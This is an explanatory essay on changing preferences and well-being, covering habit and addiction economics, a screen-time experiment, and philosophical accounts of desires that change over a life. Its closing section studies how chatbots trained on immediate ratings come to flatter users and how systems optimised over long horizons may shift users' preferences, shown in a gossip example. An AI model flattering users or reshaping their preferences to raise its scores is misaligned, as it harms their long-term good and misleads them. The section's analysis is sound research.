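Here ρ (rho) is the share of the habit that survives from one period to the next. If it is one half, someone who spends 60 minutes a day on social media has a habit stock of 60. If she stops, the stock falls to 30, then 15, then 7.5. When the stock is larger, she gets more out of another minute, so she wants it more.

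Habits make temptation more harmful. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes to a woman's daily use, and each extra minute of habit stock adds half a minute more. Her extra use is 20 minutes on the first day, 25 on the second and about 29 on the third, and eventually settles at 40. Habits aren't bad in themselves, since practising the piano can make someone want to play more.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that an addict can be fully rational, meaning that she follows a consistent plan to maximise her utility over time. She takes into account that smoking today will make her want to smoke tomorrow. If past use has a strong enough effect, some levels of use are unstable. In the example above, this would happen if each extra minute of stock added more than a minute of use. A small increase in use would then keep growing, and a small cut would lead to further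 cuts. The theory implies that people end strong addictions by stopping all at once, and that permanent price changes affect addicts more than temporary ones.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. A rise lasting only one period reduces smoking by about 3 per cent in that period, 1.5 per cent in the next, and 0.7 per cent in the period before. The fall before the rise suggests that some smokers look ahead. But smokers with self-control problems could look ahead too, so it doesn't show that smokers are following their own best plan.

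A better test is whether people want others to restrain them. A rational addict already does what she planned, so a limit on her use could only get in her way. Allcott and colleagues therefore add temptation to the theory. In their model, people value an extra minute of use more in the moment than they did when planning ahead. With no temptation and complete foresight about habits, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's theory.

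They also allow for projection bias, the tendency to expect our future wants to be like our present ones. In a study they cite, people were more likely to buy a convertible on sunny days. Projection bias also leads people to choose as if their habits will not change. A new user of an app may underestimate how much more she will want to use it in a month, and a heavy user may underestimate how much easier it will be to do without it once the habit has faded.

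### The digital-addiction experiment

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested these ideas on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random quarter were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period, and they learned of the offer three weeks before that period began. In a separate random draw, 60 per cent got a feature that let them set daily limits on their own apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit immediately.

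| What they measured | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the bonus was paid | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | People respond to payment |
| Use in the next three weeks | 19 minutes a day less | Habit |
| Use in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day less | Habit |
| Cut in use before the bonus began | 12% of what full foresight would predict | Projection bias |
| Use with optional limits, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes a day less (16%) | Self-control problems |
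| Average value placed on three more weeks of limits | $4.20 | Awareness of those problems |
| Forecasts of own use | About 6 minutes a day too low (4%) | Some naivety |

People in the bonus group could predict that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Yet they did little to cut down before the bonus began, which would have made it easier to earn. They seem to have understood how habits work but not acted on it.

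The researchers combined these results in their model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because it includes the habits that temptation builds up. The estimate also depends on further assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. Simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect than the limits had in the study, because the participants had chosen to take part and the surveys guided them through setting limits.

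In *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that platforms have changed since 2020, especially with the growth of short videos. They also stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People cut down for only a few weeks, so larger benefits may take longer to appear. But if well-being is pleasure, the experiment gives little evidence that the extra use did them much harm.

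*SwitchTube* (2026) summarises earlier findings that tools for limiting screen time usually reduce it more when they are stricter. But people may abandon a strict limit, or regret it when they have a good reason to use the app. A short delay can be a compromise. If temptation fades quickly, someone who has to wait two minutes to extend a limit will make a choice closer to the one they would have made in advance. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports a six-week experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened reduced openings by 57 per cent. However, the newsletter technosapiens, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes experiments in which people who set their own limits spent more time on an app, unless the limits were very low.

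### Which self decides what is good for her

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average participant $4.62 over three weeks. They assume that the amount of time people would have chosen in advance is right and that any extra time they chose in the moment is a mistake, though a person who enjoyed the extra time might disagree.

If 100 and 110 are amounts of well-being, and the goodness of a life is the sum of such amounts, then waiting is better for her, whatever she prefers on either day. Desire theorists, and economists who infer what is good for her from what she chooses, have more reason to care which of her rankings counts.

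We could side with the planner and use the ranking she makes before temptation arises. From day 0 to day 29 she thinks the 110 is better, and she changes her mind only on day 30. She also weighs the two days equally when she plans, because neither is the present. But the thirty days of agreement add little, since she judges from a distance on all of them. Calling her day-30 preference a bias assumes that distance gives the correct view, which is what the planner's defender has to prove. Her choices would also fit the opposite explanation, that the planner is mistaken because she can't feel the pull of a pleasure a month away. Projection bias makes this fairly plausible, since people who plan a diet just after lunch may underestimate how much they will enjoy dinner.

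The best reply comes from people who have lived both with and without limits. In the digital-addiction experiment, 78 per cent of those offered limits set ones that restricted them, and kept using them until the final weeks. By then they knew what it was like to be cut off, so it is hard to argue that they had forgotten the pleasure they were giving up. This supports the planner in their case, but it does not show that the planner is right for everyone who makes a resolution.

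Defenders could also argue from temporal neutrality that the planner is right because she gives both days equal weight. That is a good argument for waiting, but the authority then comes from the equal weights rather than from the planner. A planner who discounts steeply at a constant rate is also consistent without being neutral.

Inconsistency isn't necessarily a sign of weakness either. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a person who cares about her overall well-being at every future time, and not just her momentary satisfaction, must be time-inconsistent. Suppose that on Monday she gives a weight of one half to her overall well-being on Tuesday and a quarter to her overall well-being on Wednesday. Her overall well-being on Tuesday already includes half of Wednesday's satisfaction. On Monday, Wednesday's satisfaction gets a quarter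 directly and another quarter through Tuesday, which gives it the same weight as Tuesday's. By Tuesday it counts for only half as much as Tuesday's, so her preferences have changed even though she hasn't given in to any temptation.

We could instead trust her ranking at the moment of choice. She knows best how much she wants the 100, and nobody has to overrule her. But it is hard to extend her authority beyond that moment, because on day 30 she also has views about how to choose between day 60 and day 61, and she will reject them when day 60 comes. And if her ranking at the moment of choice were always right, people who pay for limits on their phones would be paying to make themselves worse off.

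Strotz thought that there was no neutral answer, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who inherit an estate in turn, each controlling it until he dies. He suggested trusting people to divide things between future dates that are at least a couple of years away. In his example, Mr Smith can probably compare his needs in 1960 and 1970, both then in the future, as well as anyone can. Strotz worried more about decisions that give people immediate satisfaction but leave them worse off later. These include some binding commitments, as when a man tempted by a present pleasure sells himself into bondage.

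The most cautious option is to say that one outcome is better for her only if she would prefer it at every time. This favours neither the planner nor the chooser, but it still counts some behaviour as a mistake. The naive woman who leaves her unpleasant job until Thursday, when the burden is 20, does worse by her own standards on every day of the week. Even on Monday, when she counts that 20 as 14, she would rather bear a burden of 10 that day. But this test doesn't settle whether she should take 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, because her preference between them changes over time, and we wanted a test to settle such conflicts.

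Unanimity is more useful for judging habits. Suppose a treat gives her 100 units today and takes away 110 tomorrow. With a β of 0.7, she counts tomorrow's loss as only 77, so she always favours having today's treat. But if she has one every day for five days, on the first day she values the first treat at 100 and everything that follows at −105, so even then she would rather have none than all five. She agrees on each later day, whether or not she still cares about past treats and losses. Unanimity therefore counts against the habit as a whole but not against any single treat. It doesn't settle which day she should start abstaining, because each day she would prefer to start tomorrow.

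## Desires that change over a life

A woman who breaks a plan by giving in to temptation will probably make the same plan again next month, but other changes of mind last. People convert, become parents or stop wanting to be famous, and what mattered most to them at twenty may no longer matter at fifty. Desire theories therefore have to say which of a person's desires count towards her well-being.

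In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives the example of a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He is now older and has no wish to write poems. It is hard to believe that his earlier desire, however strong, gives him any reason to write them.

Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints another of Parfit's examples, in which a young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

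Many people who think that the older man can forget about poetry also think that the Russian's wife should keep her promise. Part of the difference is moral, since the peasants need the land. It is much less obvious that losing his estates is better for the Russian himself. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that a commitment binds less when the connections between the earlier and the later person are weak. If so, the young man's ideals barely bind the middle-aged landowner, though his wife may still owe something to the young man.

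Richard Brandt thought that desire theories fail because desires change. To satisfy a person's desires as fully as possible over her life, we need a definite set of desires. But the set keeps changing, partly because of what we do to satisfy it, and Brandt doubted that this left anything to maximise. He preferred to measure well-being by happiness. Bricker (1980) faced a similar difficulty in *Prudence*. He thought that we should judge whether someone lived prudently by that person's own idea of the good, but this idea changes throughout a person's life.

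### Which desires count

One rule counts only the desires a person has now. Parfit supports a version of it, as a theory of reasons for action, by comparing "I" and "now". Most people accept that I can rationally ignore desires that aren't mine. He argues that they should therefore accept that I can now rationally ignore desires I don't have now.

This rule gives the right result about the poet. It is less convincing about a man of thirty who doesn't care about his old age and spends his savings, although he knows he will badly want the money at seventy. Parfit allows that it may be irrational not to care about one's later interests, but then the man's future desires matter only because he ought to care about them today. The rule is even less suitable as a theory of well-being. If a woman prefers her adventurous youth while she is young and her quiet old age once she is old, the better period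 depends on when we ask, and we can't say whether her life has improved.

R. M. Hare distinguished now-for-then desires, which I have now about what happens later, from then-for-then desires, which I will have later about what happens at that later time. His account of prudence sets aside now-for-then desires and counts what people want at each time for that time. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example that suits this rule. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his £50.

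Pettigrew's Fernando is a harder case for Hare. His pension scheme lets him commit irreversibly to giving 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to accept, but he expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If he regards that later preference as a lapse, he has a reason to bind himself that Erik lacks. Many people have ideals that they want to live up to even if they stop holding them. Bykvist (2022) points out in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* that someone can want to be honest in the future even if he will have become a dishonest man who hates honesty. Hare's rule also ignores desires about the order of events, such as wanting to work hard before being thanked for it.

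We could instead count all of a person's desires equally, whenever she has them. Suppose that for forty years a man wanted to be a poet, with a strength of 8, and that for his remaining ten years he will want to garden, with a strength of 9. If we multiply strength by duration, poetry gets 320 and gardening 90, so this view implies that he should spend those ten years writing poems he doesn't care about. A defender could deny that duration matters in this way, but would then need another method of totalling the desires. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, notes that totalling desires from different times requires us to compare their strengths, a notorious problem in itself, and to decide what difference their duration makes.

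Another approach counts only desires that last, or that the person endorses. This sensibly excludes the many desires that people want satisfied only if they still have them, like the wish of Brandt's six-year-old to ride a roller coaster at fifty. But a woman who leaves an oppressive sect at fifty has wanted its approval for most of her life, and that doesn't make its approval better for her than her freedom. Endorsement helps with some changes. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and sees joking as a waste of time, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity, and could pick this up from his friend Gail. If he does, his new desires will be ones he wanted to have. But the Russian endorses his socialism when he is young and keeping his land when he is older, so we still have to say which endorsement counts.

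### Judging each time by its own desires

Bykvist keeps a rule like Hare's for how well off someone is at a given time, but adds something for the life as a whole. The table uses figures from Moreno's *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025) to show how strongly the woman with the adventurous youth favours each period, with negative numbers for dislike.

| | Her adventurous youth | Her quiet old age |
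|---|---|---|
| How she feels when young | 10 | −5 |
| How she feels when old | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist calls his rule diagonalism because it uses only the 10 and the 7, which lie on the diagonal. Her youth was better for her than her old age, and this remains true after she changes her mind.

In his best example, a woman rates her youth at −2 and her old age at −4 when she is young. When she is old, she rates her youth at 4 and her old age at 2. She prefers her youth at both times. But she disliked being young when she was young and likes being old now that she is old, so it is hard to believe that her youth was the better time for her.

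Bykvist thinks that a person's attitudes towards what happens at other times affect only the value of her whole life. Suppose an author finishes her great work and falls into a coma just before its publication. Publication fulfils her lifelong project and makes her life better, although she isn't better off at any moment. Bykvist doesn't say how much such attitudes should weigh, but suggests that it may depend on how long they lasted, how they arose, how connected the person is to herself at the other time, and how valuable the things she wanted really are.

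Moreno objects that an attitude towards another time can affect how well off someone is now. Someone who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old, and not mind. If the young woman's −5 likewise means only that she would hate a quiet life now, it isn't a complaint about her old age, and the diagonal gives the right answer. But if she minds that she will end up living quietly, one of her desires goes unsatisfied while she is young. Moreno would then add up each row to find how well off she was in each period, which gives 5 in youth and 4 in old age. Adding up each column gives 7 and 2, which Moreno takes to measure how good each period was for her, given her attitudes towards it in both periods.

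Both of Moreno's methods give a lifetime total of 9. Bykvist's diagonal adds up to 17, but it would also total 9 if he gave full weight to the −5 and the −3. So they disagree about whole lives only in how much those two numbers should count.

### When the choice decides what one will want

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) applies the same idea to choices between lives. You could become a philosopher in Oxford or a folk fiddler in Sweden, and you would come to prefer whichever life you chose. Or you are considering marriage, and you know that you would wish you were single if you married, and wish you were married if you didn't. The preferences you will actually have can't guide your choice, because you can't know what they will be until you know what you will choose.

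Bykvist compares how much you would favour each life if you were living it. Suppose that if you married you would become exacting, and would rate your marriage −2 and single life 0, while if you stayed single you would rate single life 6 and marriage 8. Single life is better for you, at 6 against −2, even though you would spend it wishing you had married. He doesn't subtract anything for regret, because the 6 is already your rating of a single life with that regret in it.

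This requires us to compare how strongly a person would favour each of two lives in which she held different values. Bykvist replies that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. A more serious objection is that the method ignores what the person cares about when she decides. A devoted doctor might be offered a job that would turn her into a contented cynic. If she would be slightly more pleased with her life as a cynic than with her life as a doctor, the method implies that the cynic's life is better for her. Bykvist favours a theory that counts objective value as well as attitudes, so he could reply that the cynic's life has less objective value. But this reply wouldn't help if the two lives had equal objective value.

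### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew gives the person who is deciding a share in the answer. He treats a person as a collective of selves, each of them the person at some time with the values she has then. The value of an option is

V = a(1) × u(1) + a(2) × u(2) + … + a(n) × u(n)

where u(1) is how much the first self values the option, a(1) is the weight of that self, and the weights add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person uses these averages in ordinary calculations of expected value.

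A vote among a person's past, present and future selves would not always produce a winner. Suppose a woman's past self ranks teaching above law and law above medicine, her present self ranks law above medicine and medicine above teaching, and her future self ranks medicine above teaching and teaching above law. A majority then prefers teaching to law, law to medicine, and medicine to teaching, so each career loses to another. Averages can't produce such a cycle.

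One of Pettigrew's main examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job, which allows some independence, would suit her. Police work would frustrate her now, but people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. The figures below are illustrative, and the past self is not part of his example.

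| Aneri's selves | Years | Conservation officer | Police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Future, in the job she chose | 40 | 10 | 11 |

| How the selves are weighted | Conservation officer | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Present self only | 10 | 4 |
| Present and future selves equally | 10 | 7.5 |
| Present and future selves by years | 10 | 10.8 |
| All selves by years | 9.6 | 9.1 |

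If only the present and future selves count, Aneri should join the police when her future self gets more than six-sevenths of the weight. Weighting selves by years gives her future self well over that share. If her past self also counts, conservation is again the better choice. Her choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to them.

He thinks past selves can have a claim to some weight. If an earlier self made sacrifices that benefit the present self, the present self may owe her something in return, as we may owe something to other people whose sacrifices benefit us. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost interest and committed herself to particle physics. Some friends now invite her to join their new band. On his view, she might owe her younger self a little consideration if she still benefits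 from the discipline she acquired by practising. It is hard to see how she could repay someone who will never know about it, though the same is true of promises to the dead.

The averages also depend on measuring all the selves on the same scale. If we doubled the numbers for the future police officer, she would win in every row of the second table except the first. One rule Pettigrew discusses sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But that assumes a passionate twenty-year-old and a placid seventy-year-old care equally about their favourite things. Brandt could fairly say that the proposal gives us something to maximise only once we have settled the scale and the weights, and that the person's desires settle neither.

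### Choosing what one cannot imagine

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices in which people don't know what they will come to value. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, because nobody can know what they are like without having them, as with the taste of a new fruit. Some are personally transformative, because they change what people care about. Having a first child may be both. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose parenthood by imagining how much they will like it, since they have no sound basis for estimating this. She suggests that they could choose according to whether they want to discover what it is like and who they will become.

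Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, thinks that discovery isn't worth enough to settle a choice like whether to have a child. In his example, having a child is worth 10 units for what one finds out, minus 5 for never learning what a childless life would have been like, plus anything from −100 to 100 for the experience of being that child's parent. Remaining childless is worth −5 on the same reckoning, plus a life worth between 20 and 60. The totals run from −95 to 105 with a child and from 15 to 55 without one. Discovery shifts each range by only 5 units, which is too little to decide between them. He also points out that a childless life brings its own discoveries, because nobody at thirty knows what it will be like to be childless at seventy.

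Another reply, which Pettigrew discusses, treats ignorance of one's future values like any other ignorance. A woman who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would value parenthood at 80 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at −50 can calculate an expected value of 41. Paul objects that these probabilities come from other people's experience, and that it is inauthentic to rely on them for such a personal choice. That seems too strong, since we also rely on other people's experience when we choose a career or a country to live in, and we don't usually think those choices are any less our own.

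Kauppinen thinks people should choose mainly by what an option means for their achievements, relationships and commitments, and less by how it will feel. Gauguin couldn't know what life in Tahiti would be like, but he could judge that becoming a great artist was better for him than remaining a mediocre one. Someone might have a child as the next stage in a relationship, or remain childless for the sake of a cause. Kauppinen adds that feelings matter less here than people expect. Research on affective forecasting, or predicting one's own emotions, finds that people overestimate how long events such as a break-up or the loss of a limb will affect them. He makes an exception for cases such as caring for a severely disabled child without support, but says we already know that these will be hard.

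His advice works best when a person's commitments stay the same after the choice. A woman who stays childless for a political cause may lose interest in it at forty-five, and one who has a child may stop caring about her other commitments. The finding that people's moods recover also doesn't help a desire theorist much, because it shows that a person may be about as happy either way but leaves open which life she would prefer.

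### How much people expect to change

Anyone who plans for later selves also has to expect them to be different. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People generally remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted, so that 38-year-olds, for example, reported changing more since 28 than 28-year-olds expected to change by 38. In one study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

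Critics have suggested that people exaggerate how much they have changed, so the mistake might be in memory rather than prediction. The researchers had compared their results with a survey that measured a group of Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart, and the actual changes were close to the remembered ones. That makes faulty memory a less likely explanation, at least for personality.

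Another criticism is statistical. Suppose a woman rates her openness at 4 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to be at 3 or 5 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 4, so the researchers would record an expected change of 0, although she is sure that she will change by 1. Someone who looks back knows which way she moved, so she reports the full change. This could produce much of the difference between predicted and reported change without any illusion. It doesn't explain the concert prices as easily, because anyone who knows that tastes drift should expect to like her present favourite less in ten years. But people may also have avoided the older band because they had already seen it, and nobody had to pay.

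### Learning to want less

Aneri's values would change to fit her job, and we may not mind that. Desires that shrink to fit what others allow are more troubling. The political theorist Jon Elster compared people with such desires to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and philosophers now call these desires adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen worried that very poor people and oppressed wives learn to be content with little, and that any theory that measures their well-being by their desires would therefore imply that they are doing reasonably well.

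Suppose a girl longs to go to school, but her family forbids it. At forty she favours her life with a strength of 5, but she would have favoured an educated life with a strength of 7 had she lived it. Diagonalism implies that keeping her at home was worse for her, because 5 is less than 7. But education might also have raised her standards and made her more aware of what she was missing. If she would therefore have favoured her educated life with a strength of only 4, diagonalism implies that keeping her at home was better for her.

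A weighted average can be even more permissive. Suppose hypnosis could make Aneri adore filing. Her present self gives a life of filing 0 and her self in each of the forty future years gives it 20, so weighting by years produces an average of 19.5, far above the average for either career. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry, which he calls the Stoic objection after the ancient philosophers who advised people to adjust their desires to the world. He answers that a person may give less weight to selves whose values are far from her own. If each year of loving filing had a hundredth of the weight of the present year, the average would fall to 5.7. But then a bigot deciding whether to reform would also give little weight to the values of his reformed self, which is the difficulty Brink raised against Parfit.

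Later approval isn't enough, then. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar problem for governments that "nudge" people, or steer their choices without forbidding any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge that it made them better off. Paul and Sunstein have since pointed out that when a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it only because their values have changed.

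Many theorists respond by counting only autonomous desires, and both of Bykvist's papers assume that the attitudes in his tables are equally autonomous and well informed. But it is hard to exclude the girl's contentment without excluding too much. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that values change both through outside forces and from within, and that theories of autonomy have hardly considered these changes. Aneri's police values, for example, would come partly from her colleagues. Someone who loses a limb and comes to value a quieter life has adapted to a restriction, and many disabled people resent the suggestion that their satisfaction is a symptom. A reasonable test is whether the person would keep her new desires if she had the old options back and understood them. The fox fails this test, because he would eat the grapes if he could reach them. The test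 doesn't always give an answer, because a woman who has spent forty years without schooling may no longer be able to take up the options she lost.

### The contented patient

Doctors have to answer the same question when they treat people with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. A person's experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Her critical interests are in what she thinks makes her life a good one, such as raising her children well or keeping her independence. Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spent her days with paints, mystery novels and peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and whom a medical student thought one of the happiest people he had known.

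Suppose that Margo, who has dementia, signed a document before she fell ill refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed the condition. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thinks the doctors should withhold the drugs, even though she is enjoying her life. She can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so in his view her earlier one still counts as hers. Following it respects her autonomy, and he thinks it is also best for her, because her critical interests outlast her awareness of them.

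Suppose that Margo used to rate a life with dementia at −8 and now favours her days with a strength of 5. On the diagonal of Bykvist's table, her present life is good for her while she lives it. Whether continuing it makes her whole life better depends on how much the −8 counts. The factors Bykvist mentions conflict here, because Margo held the old attitude for decades but little now connects her to the woman who held it.

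Dworkin has a good argument that we can let the older man forget about poetry without also letting Margo have her antibiotics, even though both have lost an earlier desire. The man reconsidered and stopped caring about poetry, while Margo lost the ability to reconsider. An old desire has much less claim on someone who has rejected it than on someone who has merely become unable to think about it.

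Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, argued in response to Dworkin that doctors should protect the interests of the patient in front of them. She doubted that most people have such definite views about the shape of their lives, since many, presumably including Strawson's Episodic people, take life one day at a time. She also pointed out that people who sign advance directives know very little about what dementia will be like for them. Dementia is a transformative experience in Paul's sense, and if people exaggerate the effects of other misfortunes, they may well exaggerate this one. The healthy Margo might have been imagining how a healthy woman would feel living like that. But Dresser's point about ignorance doesn't apply to a person who doesn't want to end up that way however pleasant it is.

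Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), questioned whether patients like Margo have lost as much as Dworkin supposed. She argued that to value something, a person must think that it is worth wanting and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, but doesn't need a view of their life as a whole. People with moderate Alzheimer's often think this way about their families or their work. One of her examples is a man with the disease who took pride in helping with a researcher's project, which he thought worthwhile, and thought little of the games at his day centre. Jaworska concluded that such patients still have critical interests, and that carers should help them act on the values they have now.

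If she is right, some patients have changed their minds, and Dworkin's reply about the poet is no longer a reason to follow their earlier instructions. His reply still applies to patients who enjoy things but no longer value anything. The case for following the instructions is stronger for these patients, and strongest when they are also in distress, because then their earlier wishes and their present comfort both count against prolonging their lives.

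## AI systems between users' present satisfaction and their later good

Margo's doctors have to choose between what she wanted earlier and what she enjoys now. Companies that build chatbots make a similar choice when they decide which of a user's judgments to train on, and they rely heavily on those made right after reading a reply. That works well for questions with checkable answers. But people also ask chatbots about their marriages, careers and moral dilemmas, where the most comforting reply may not be the most useful.

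### How a momentary judgment becomes the target

Most chatbots are large language models, programs that produce text after training on huge amounts of it. Developers then adjust them with a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. People compare replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. In the usual version, the probability that people pick reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
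3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores.

None of these steps accounts for what happens to the user next week. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. A comforting reply is worth 4 units of well-being to her that evening but −5 over the next month, because she never raises the problem. A frank reply is worth 1 that evening and 3 later, which makes it 5 units better for her overall. But if the people choosing between the replies give later effects only a fifth of their proper weight, the comforting reply scores 3 and the frank one 1.6, and about 80 per cent of them will pick the comforting one.

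More ratings won't correct this, because the error is systematic and extra ratings reduce only random error. The standard error of the 80 per cent estimate falls from 4 percentage points with 100 ratings to 0.04 with a million, but the estimate still measures the wrong thing.

People can't see the later effects when they choose, which is a greater difficulty than present bias. Raters who judge replies to other people's messages know even less about those effects. Present bias probably isn't the main cause, because in this example people would choose the frank reply if they gave later effects more than 0.375 of their proper weight, and the average estimate of present bias for rewards other than money was 0.75.

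Ratings of single replies also miss harms that build up over many conversations. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling him once that the other person is probably busy does no harm. Telling him this for weeks may stop him from facing the truth, but no single rating would show that. If he says a month later that he regrets the conversations, developers can't easily tell which replies led to the regret.

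An additive theorist can object as strongly as a holist to training AI systems on users' present satisfaction, because it leaves out most of the moments that add up to a person's lifetime well-being.

### Evidence and argument in two recent papers

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on immediate preferences at the expense of later consequences. They review research on thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and describe immediate benefits and possible later harms in each area. For example, people can use a chatbot to practise a difficult conversation, but those who hand over all such problems may lose the skill of dealing with them.

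The review presents no new data, and the research it covers varies in strength. One of the firmer findings comes from a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. The claims about whole societies, such as that private comfort from chatbots will weaken public grief and solidarity, are much more speculative. Some findings are favourable. For example, companion chatbots seem to reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network.

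Even the firmer findings show only that using AI can cause harm later, not that training on quick ratings causes that harm. The specialists might have lost just as much expertise using a system that nobody had trained to please them. Denton and colleagues accept that training isn't the only cause, but claim that it can make the risks worse.

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Their evidence includes experiments in which chatbots endorsed questionable views far more often than people did, and in which flattering chatbots made users more dependent and less inclined to behave well towards others. They also cite press reports of people who became delusional over days of conversation, though such reports can't show how often this happens.

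This is fairly good evidence that chatbots flatter people and that flattery can do harm. But Anderson and colleagues don't test whether developers could train a chatbot to serve people's long-term good. They compare the proposed mode to a mentor or therapist willing to say unwelcome things. A good mentor also finds out how her advice turned out, though, while developers rarely learn what happened after a chatbot gave advice.

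### Engagement, and preferences that the system changes

Before chatbots became popular, researchers studied a similar problem on platforms that recommend videos and posts. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. The platform in the model aims to make its users better off, but it can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay.

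In a simplified example of how engagement can mislead, a woman opens an app to watch one video, which is worth 8 units to her. After each video she may feel an impulse to watch another, and she always gives in.

| Chance of an impulse after each video | Average videos per visit | Value of the visit if each extra video costs her 1 | Value of the visit if each extra video is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
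| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1 | 17 |

If the extra videos waste a user's time, she watches more and gets less out of it as her impulse to watch grows stronger. Eventually the visit leaves her worse off than not visiting, and on reflection she deletes the app. In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, some users also quit suddenly after a steady rise in engagement. If she is glad of the extra videos, the same rise in viewing is good for her, but the platform records ten videos in both cases.

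Many platforms later moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", but according to Denton and colleagues, they mostly measured it by whether people stayed engaged and kept coming back. This measure would alert a platform to the woman who deletes the app, but not to the one who keeps returning for visits worth 4 when they could have been worth 7.

In this example, the woman's reflective preferences stay the same, but Micah Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A Markov decision process, a common model of decision problems, specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each set of preferences the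 person might have. The system's actions can change which set she has, so she may value the same step differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods may then reward questionable influence on her preferences.

Suppose a chatbot can spend each day either helping a woman with her novel or gossiping with her about celebrities. She now rates a day on the novel at 10 and a day of gossip at 2. But a single day of gossip would change her tastes, and from then on she would rate gossip at 12 and the novel at 3.

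| Preferences that count | Ten days on the novel | Ten days of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Her original ones | 100 | 20 |
| The ones she has on each day | 100 | 110 |
| The ones she would have after gossip | 30 | 120 |

The middle row gives each day's value according to the preferences she has at the time, as in Bykvist's diagonalism. A system that maximises the total of these values will give her gossip, although she would have objected at the start.

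The change raises total satisfaction only over a period longer than five days. A system that considered only today's rating would choose the novel, which scores 10 rather than 2. Myopia therefore gives users some protection, and training a system to keep people satisfied for months could encourage it to change what satisfies them. This is a serious problem for the proposal to correct myopia simply by lengthening the horizon.

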